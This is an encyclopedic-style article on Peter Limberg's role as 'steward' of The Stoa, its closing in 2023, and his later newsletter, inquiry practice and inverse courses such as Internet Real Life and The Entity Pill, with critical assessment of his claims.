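Limberg prefers the title "steward" for his role at The Stoa. The Creative Introvert, a podcast that interviewed him, calls him The Stoa's "creator", and Terry Patten's podcast notes, carried in Lystn's *034 Peter Limberg*, use "community convenor". Limberg was already using "steward" in 2020, when Cody mentioned watching him work out in his newsletters what a steward of The Stoa was.

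A steward looks after something on someone else's behalf. Limberg did found The Stoa and host many of its sessions, so the title mainly serves to reject the roles of teacher, who is supposed to know more than the students, and community leader, who has members to look after.

Limberg has a good case for not being a teacher, since with Sivers he asked short questions and offered few answers. He has a weaker case for disowning the community. He says he never wanted to create one, and What Is Emerging's *The Problem of Terrible Communities* (2023) reports that he described The Stoa as an "imaginary community" that rests on a shared mood and is always forming and dissolving. Some participants seem to have felt a firmer attachment. Cody wanted The Stoa to earn Limberg a living, because otherwise Limberg might have to do other work and "we all have to pick up the pieces".

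The title also makes Limberg sound less powerful than he was. He ends his 2025 account by asking readers not to ask him how to build a Stoa: "That's not my job. I am just the steward." The refusal is reasonable, since a person can run a place well without knowing how to make another, though Limberg had once given a talk on how to build one. But "just" is misleading, because he invited guests and sometimes chose their subject, as he did with Asparouhova. He also decided who would speak in Sivers's session and when it would stop. In 2023 he ended the public venue, and he doesn't mention in his account asking anyone's permission or offering to hand it over.

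A steward normally answers to an owner, but Limberg names no board or membership that could have overruled him. In the same piece, he says he is at his best when he treats The Stoa as an art project that can "come and go at any moment". That description fits his role better, because an artist can end a project without holding a vote.

### The daemon and the closing

If Limberg was a steward for anything, it was what he called the "daemon", from the Greek *daimon*, a spirit or lesser god. Socrates spoke of a divine sign that held him back from mistakes, and Marcus Aurelius used *daimon* for the guiding reason in each person. Limberg's daemon was an intense creative energy that brought "a sense of perfect knowingness" but could exist only in "deep unknowingness". In other words, he felt sure of the next step as long as he didn't claim to know where it led. The idea was part of the programme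 almost from the start. An episode with Jenkinson called "Daemon, Death, and Being Visited by a God" came out on 2 April 2020.

Limberg divides the public years into four seasons. Each had its own logo of "Stoa Marcus", a mascot based on Marcus Aurelius, drawn by a different illustrator. The first Marcus was fresh-faced and naive, the second was cool and fully committed, the third had accepted what he used to deny, and the fourth was more masculine. Limberg says the logos represented whatever he was working through at the time, so the seasons reflect changes in him more than changes in the programme.

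Some people found the fourth logo cool or attractive, and others found it embarrassing. Limberg softened it and put flowers around the figure, which he hadn't wanted to do. He came to see this as a sign of audience capture, which means changing one's work to please its followers. By his account, he then lost the creative impulse.

Fuller, who shut Rebel Wisdom in 2022, had described a similar problem before Limberg closed The Stoa. America Magazine quotes his explanation that people who work outside institutions depend on their audience, so "audience feedback becomes a warping factor". Fuller worried about thinkers who question one political orthodoxy and end up devoted to the opposite one. Limberg's only concrete example of the pressure is some flowers on a logo. On this evidence his case was mild, though he may have felt the pressure in other ways that he doesn't describe.

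His explanation also has a gap. Giving in over the logo was a betrayal only if the daemon was worth following, but Limberg says he lost trust in the daemon too, and he now thinks some of his insight in those years was false. If so, a little resistance from the audience might have been healthy.

He also mentions a simpler reason. People were meeting in person again, and he no longer wanted to run so many online events. This probably explains a good deal. The Stoa had grown out of lockdown, and Limberg declared the end of the public Stoa on 28 June 2023, less than eight weeks after the World Health Organization ended its COVID-19 emergency on 5 May.

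Limberg says the public period lasted 3.5 years, but according to the dates it lasted about three years and three months. He also felt that the fourth season ended too early. If each season began in March, as the yearly logos suggest, the fourth lasted only about three months.

One follower later wrote to Limberg that The Stoa had felt like a commons, "briefly, and beautifully, outside the gravity of monetised mindsets". Six days after the closing, Limberg offered paying subscribers an unlisted playlist of 25 sessions from the archive. He made the offer in a newsletter entry, *Wisdom Commons > Meta-Crisis* (2023), which he signed as Peter Limberger.

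## Inverse courses, newsletter and advisory work since 2023

When Limberg offered the playlist to paying subscribers in July 2023, he was "betting on wisdom to answer the meta-crisis", meaning the global crises that, in this scene's view, share deeper causes. He wanted a "wisdom commons", a place that would make wisdom more common. A paywall is unusual for a commons, and most of his later projects are a similar compromise between an open venue and a private one.

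Limberg's main outlet since then has been Less Foolish, a Substack newsletter. In November 2023, after a month of testing formats in private, he tried adding group sessions. *Discovering Wisdom* (Limberg, 2023) announced four Thursdays of "collective inquiry" for paying subscribers.

By autumn 2025 he was publishing about once a week. The twelve entries from 6 September to 5 December cover power, conspiracy theories and business management, among other things, and three of them mainly promote courses. In the first he promised never to write about wisdom again, but two months later he announced a course called The Wise Agency.

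His name appears as Peter Limberger in these entries and on recent pages of Metalabel, a site where artists and writers sell work together. It is unclear when the spelling changed. One copy of a July 2023 entry has "Limberger", while a copy of the November 2023 entry has "Limberg". On Metalabel, his own profile lists a 2025 course under "Limberger", but *Katherine Dee*, the profile of one of his co-hosts, lists it under "Limberg".

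### Into the dark forest

When Limberg stopped holding public events, he could draw on an existing idea for what to do instead. In 2019 Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, compared the internet to a "dark forest", an image from Liu Cixin's science-fiction novels. *Against the Dark Forest* explains that the novels offer an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has met any aliens if the universe is full of life. Every advanced civilisation has to destroy any other it finds, so the survivors keep quiet. Strickler thought people online were also going quiet by moving to newsletters, group chats and other places that search engines don't index.

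*Against the Dark Forest* accepts that the image fits a common experience but warns that analogies affect what people build. Someone who pictures the open internet as a forest full of killers has little reason to repair it.

Limberg contributed to *The Dark Forest Anthology of the Internet*, a book about "how to survive on the internet", according to Metalabel's *Peter Limberger*. Strickler and the writer Caroline Busta also contributed. The book went to a second printing.

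In 2024 the founder of Daylight, an early fan of The Stoa, invited Limberg to be the company's philosopher-in-residence. Daylight makes a tablet with a paper-like screen and markets it as a calmer kind of computer. Limberg felt a similar energy around the company and decided to bring The Stoa back, but in private or behind a paywall. He says this relieved him of the pressure to create a community. His account is the only evidence for the residency, and he doesn't say what the work was or how long it lasted.

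### The inquiry practice

Limberg had also been seeing people one to one since January 2021. In *Back in Philosophical Business*, an undated newsletter entry, he counts more than 200 "inquiries" with start-up founders, consultants, artists and celebrities. People come to him with what he calls an existential knot. They are deeply confused about something that feels deeply important, but can't say exactly what confuses them or why it matters.

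At that point he offered three services. Up to six clients at a time could have 90-minute sessions over one to six months. Newcomers could bring a single knot to a one-off session of about an hour, which he placed in the "gift economy". He also offered small groups that met over a month.

His mentor was the practical philosopher Andrew Taggart, with whom he began private inquiries in 2013. For Taggart, an inquiry is an unrehearsed conversation that first shows people they don't know what they thought they knew, then brings them greater clarity. Limberg adds that the philosopher must share their confusion. In *Inquiring with Unknowing*, written about four and a half years after he started, he is still unsure what the practice is, what to call it, how to price and promote it, and whether to rely on it for a living. He discussed the practice on the podcast Coaches Rising in June 2025.

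In *Practical Metaphilosophy*, Limberg distinguishes four kinds of helper. A philosopher brings clarity about a person's way in life, and a coach helps them accomplish things along it. A therapist brings "loving acceptance" to whatever blocks the way, and a spiritual guide helps the person align with it wholly. He admits that real practitioners overlap. He claims that people who don't know what kind of help they need should see a philosopher first, because philosophy is best suited to distinguishing the other kinds.

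That claim is convenient for a philosopher with clients, and Limberg himself gives a good objection to it. He says philosophy is the love of wisdom, and that a person can love wisdom without being wise. If so, a philosopher may well lack the judgement to sort other people's problems. Someone whose confusion comes from an illness needs a person trained to recognise it. Limberg does say that a good inquirer will refer people elsewhere when necessary. As for results, he reports that clients often tell him they feel lighter.

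### What makes a course inverse

The inverse course applies the same not-knowing to a group. Limberg defines its teacher as someone who "does not know more than the students" but stewards the group so that its members can "teach the teacher". He compares it only with the traditional course, but it also differs from two formats that it resembles more closely.

| Format | Where the knowledge comes from | Usual aim |
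|---|---|---|
| Lecture course | The teacher | Pass on knowledge or skills |
| Seminar | Shared reading and discussion, led by someone who knows the field | Teach students to interpret and argue |
| Support group | Members' own experience | Help members with a shared trouble |
| Inverse course | The participants, with a host who claims no superior knowledge | Find knowledge that nobody has yet put into words |

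Limberg credits the French philosopher Jacques Rancière and his book *The Ignorant Schoolmaster*, which tells the story of Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher exiled to what is now Belgium in the early nineteenth century. Jacotot had to teach French to Flemish speakers but knew no Flemish, so he gave them a bilingual edition of the novel *Télémaque*, and they worked it out themselves. Rancière concludes that constant explanation "stultifies" students by teaching them that they can't understand anything without an explainer, and that emancipation begins when they trust their own intelligence.

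Jacotot's success doesn't show that a group can find knowledge that is "lying dormant and unspoken", as Limberg wants, or how it would know that it had succeeded. Jacotot's students used a book to learn French, which other people already knew, and any French speaker could check their sentences.

The two also differ about equality. Rancière starts from the assumption that everyone, including the teacher, is equally intelligent. Limberg reverses the old ranking, so that the students have the wisdom and the teacher lacks it.

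### Internet Real Life

Limberg's fullest attempt at an inverse course was Internet Real Life, which he hosted with Katherine Dee, a reporter on internet culture. A first season ran in November 2024. The second had four Friday sessions on Zoom in April 2025:

- 4 April: Molly Soda, an artist known for performances on the internet.
- 11 April: Günseli Yalcinkaya, a critic and contributing editor at the magazine *Dazed*.
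- 18 April: Sean Monahan, a trend forecaster from K-HOLE, the group that coined "normcore".
- 25 April: August Lamm, an activist and author of the pamphlet *You Don't Need a Smartphone*.

In each two-hour session, the guest spent the first hour presenting and taking questions, and the group spent the second in an unrecorded inquiry. The syllabus included assigned readings. Limberg recommended paying $100 for the series, or $40 for a single session or for people short of money, and the hosts and guests shared the proceeds. Metalabel lists a limited run of 111 tickets as sold out, but it labels his other finished courses the same way, so this may only mean that sales had closed.

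The course began with a simple history in which optimists believed, from the 1990s to the early 2000s, that the internet would save everyone, and pessimists believed, from the mid-2010s to the early 2020s, that it would destroy everyone. The hosts thought both groups were too certain. Their outline gave only three question marks for the content of a third position, "internet realism", which they asked participants to work out.

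The history is too neat, because pessimism had hardly ended by December 2025. Reason's *Did the Internet Break Our Sense of Reality* (2025), an interview with Dee from that month, describes politicians who still worry about online extremism and parents who still worry about short videos. Dee still recommends realism as the remedy. She compares the internet to fairyland, a place with different rules that people visit and hope to return from sane.

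After the first season, Limberg had concluded that no realism was possible while screens drew people in without any conscious choice. He named this "The Pull" and wrote a guide to resisting it, based on what had helped him. In *Overcome The Pull* he reduces the idea to three premises: The Pull is an unconscious force, it negates the consciousness of anyone who gives in to it, and nobody makes a real choice without consciousness. He wants people to use the internet deliberately, not to give it up. *The Road From The Pull* calls removing technology outright "a foolish quest", and *The Fronts of The Pull* names screens, correspondence and entertainment as the places to resist.

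The advice is sensible, but the theory behind it is weak. Limberg says that people who believe they are unaffected are lying to themselves, so nobody's experience could count as evidence against him. His premises also imply that a person caught in The Pull can't choose to leave, so any useful choice has to be made beforehand, such as leaving the phone in another room.

As host of Internet Real Life, Limberg gave up only part of a teacher's authority. He did not claim to know the answer, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but he and Dee chose the question, the guests and the three-part history that framed the discussion. For the first hour, a guest was in the teacher's position, usually with years of experience in the subject.

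By Rancière's standard, a host can set the reading and still be an ignorant schoolmaster. In his account, Jacotot told his students what to do and insisted that they do it, but left their understanding to them.

It is harder to tell whether the participants taught anyone. Limberg considers the method "validated" for him because he learned so much, but he was judging his own course. The best evidence would be a participant's idea that changed the group's conclusions. If this happened, it was probably during the unrecorded hour.

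### The Entity Pill and the 2025 reassessment

The Entity Pill, from the summer of 2024, was Limberg's first experiment of this kind. Its subject was "discarnate entities", or unseen beings such as demons and angels, and he launched it after writing publicly about his own encounters with them. The guests included psychiatrists, monks, occultists and neuroscientists. In *The Entity Pill* he says the series "straddles the line between skepticism and belief" and would help sceptics understand believers better and give believers practical tools. He also predicts that at least one side of the culture war will come to believe in such beings without irony.

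The series probably leaned further towards belief than he suggests. Sceptics can study why people report demons without deciding whether demons exist, but he also lists among the results techniques for "protecting oneself from malicious entities", which are mainly useful to someone who thinks such entities might exist. He called the new field "transperspectival demonology".

Limberg says the series led him "into the loving arms of tradition", and in *How Not to Build a Stoa* he states, "I am a Christian now." The entry is undated but most likely comes from April 2025, since he describes Internet Real Life as still going on. Looking back at the whole project, he concludes that its early years involved *prelest*, an Eastern Orthodox term for spiritual delusion. He still thinks he was in touch with "something creatively truthful" in those years, but he doesn't say which of his insights were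 false. He had just spent a series studying how to guard against harmful spirits, which may have made the daemon harder to trust, though he doesn't make that connection.

He is more relaxed about the unopened coffee shop, though he partly regrets announcing it to The Stoa's audience, because people keep asking about it. As a first step, he sold a coffee called The Stoic Smile with an illustrated zine. He lost interest after a limited release, feeling that he was "just selling a novelty coffee product".

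In the entry, Limberg also announced that he would soon give a remote presentation "at Harvard". He didn't give the subject, the date, or the name of the department or group that invited him. Harvard has many schools and student societies, so the announcement is weak evidence of academic recognition. No other record shows that the talk took place.

### Semi-public again

For The Stoa's sixth season, Limberg planned to keep some private events and bring back public ones. By early June he was inviting newsletter readers to a session with Edward Lamont and *Getting Things Done* author David Allen, and to another with Marta Ceccarelli on the internet's dark forests.

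Two four-week courses followed in the autumn, and buyers chose their own price for each. The Stoa listed Worldview Studies for 17 October to 7 November, with Rina Nicolae among the collaborators and a recommended price of $40. The listing included the question "When the culture war ends, what begins?" An entry from 6 October on the same subject compares solarpunk, which imagines a green future with advanced technology, with archeofuturism, a far-right vision that joins technology to archaic values. Limberg, who had mapped the groups fighting the culture war in 2018, was now comparing the futures they wanted.

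The Wise Agency ran on four Wednesdays from 19 November to 10 December, at a recommended $50. "High agency" is a fashionable term in the technology industry for the ability to get things done. Limberg thinks this ability is worth having, and in *How To Win Friends and Get Things Done ... With Wisdom?* he recommends Allen's book and Dale Carnegie's. But he objects in *High Agency to Wise Agency* that people can use the ability wisely or foolishly. The writer Paul Millerd, one of the collaborators, gave a talk in late November and called the subject "a fun topic to think through" in *On Wise Agency, Part 1* (2025). The listings for both courses call them "experimental" but don't use the term "inverse course". A series with invited speakers and optional sessions may be closer to the old Stoa.

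### Artificial intelligence

Limberg doesn't develop an argument about AI in his newsletter entries from these years. He comes closest in *Overcome The Pull*, where he says that people need collective wisdom to deal with "the existential risks posed by accelerated technology", and that they can't reach it while screens control their attention. AI may be part of what he means, but he doesn't name it or say how wiser groups would reduce the danger. On 9 June 2025, Ari Kuschnir and Schuyler Brown led a session at The Stoa called "AI Embodiment".

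Limberg used an AI system to generate the first logo for The Stoic Smile. He thought it looked good but "never quite felt right", so the cartoonist Chester Brown redrew it. He had also planned to keep The Stoa half-hidden and had long avoided describing it in public, but by 2025 anyone could get a description of it from ChatGPT. Limberg found that description "pretty accurate", decided that there was "no hiding now", and wrote one himself.
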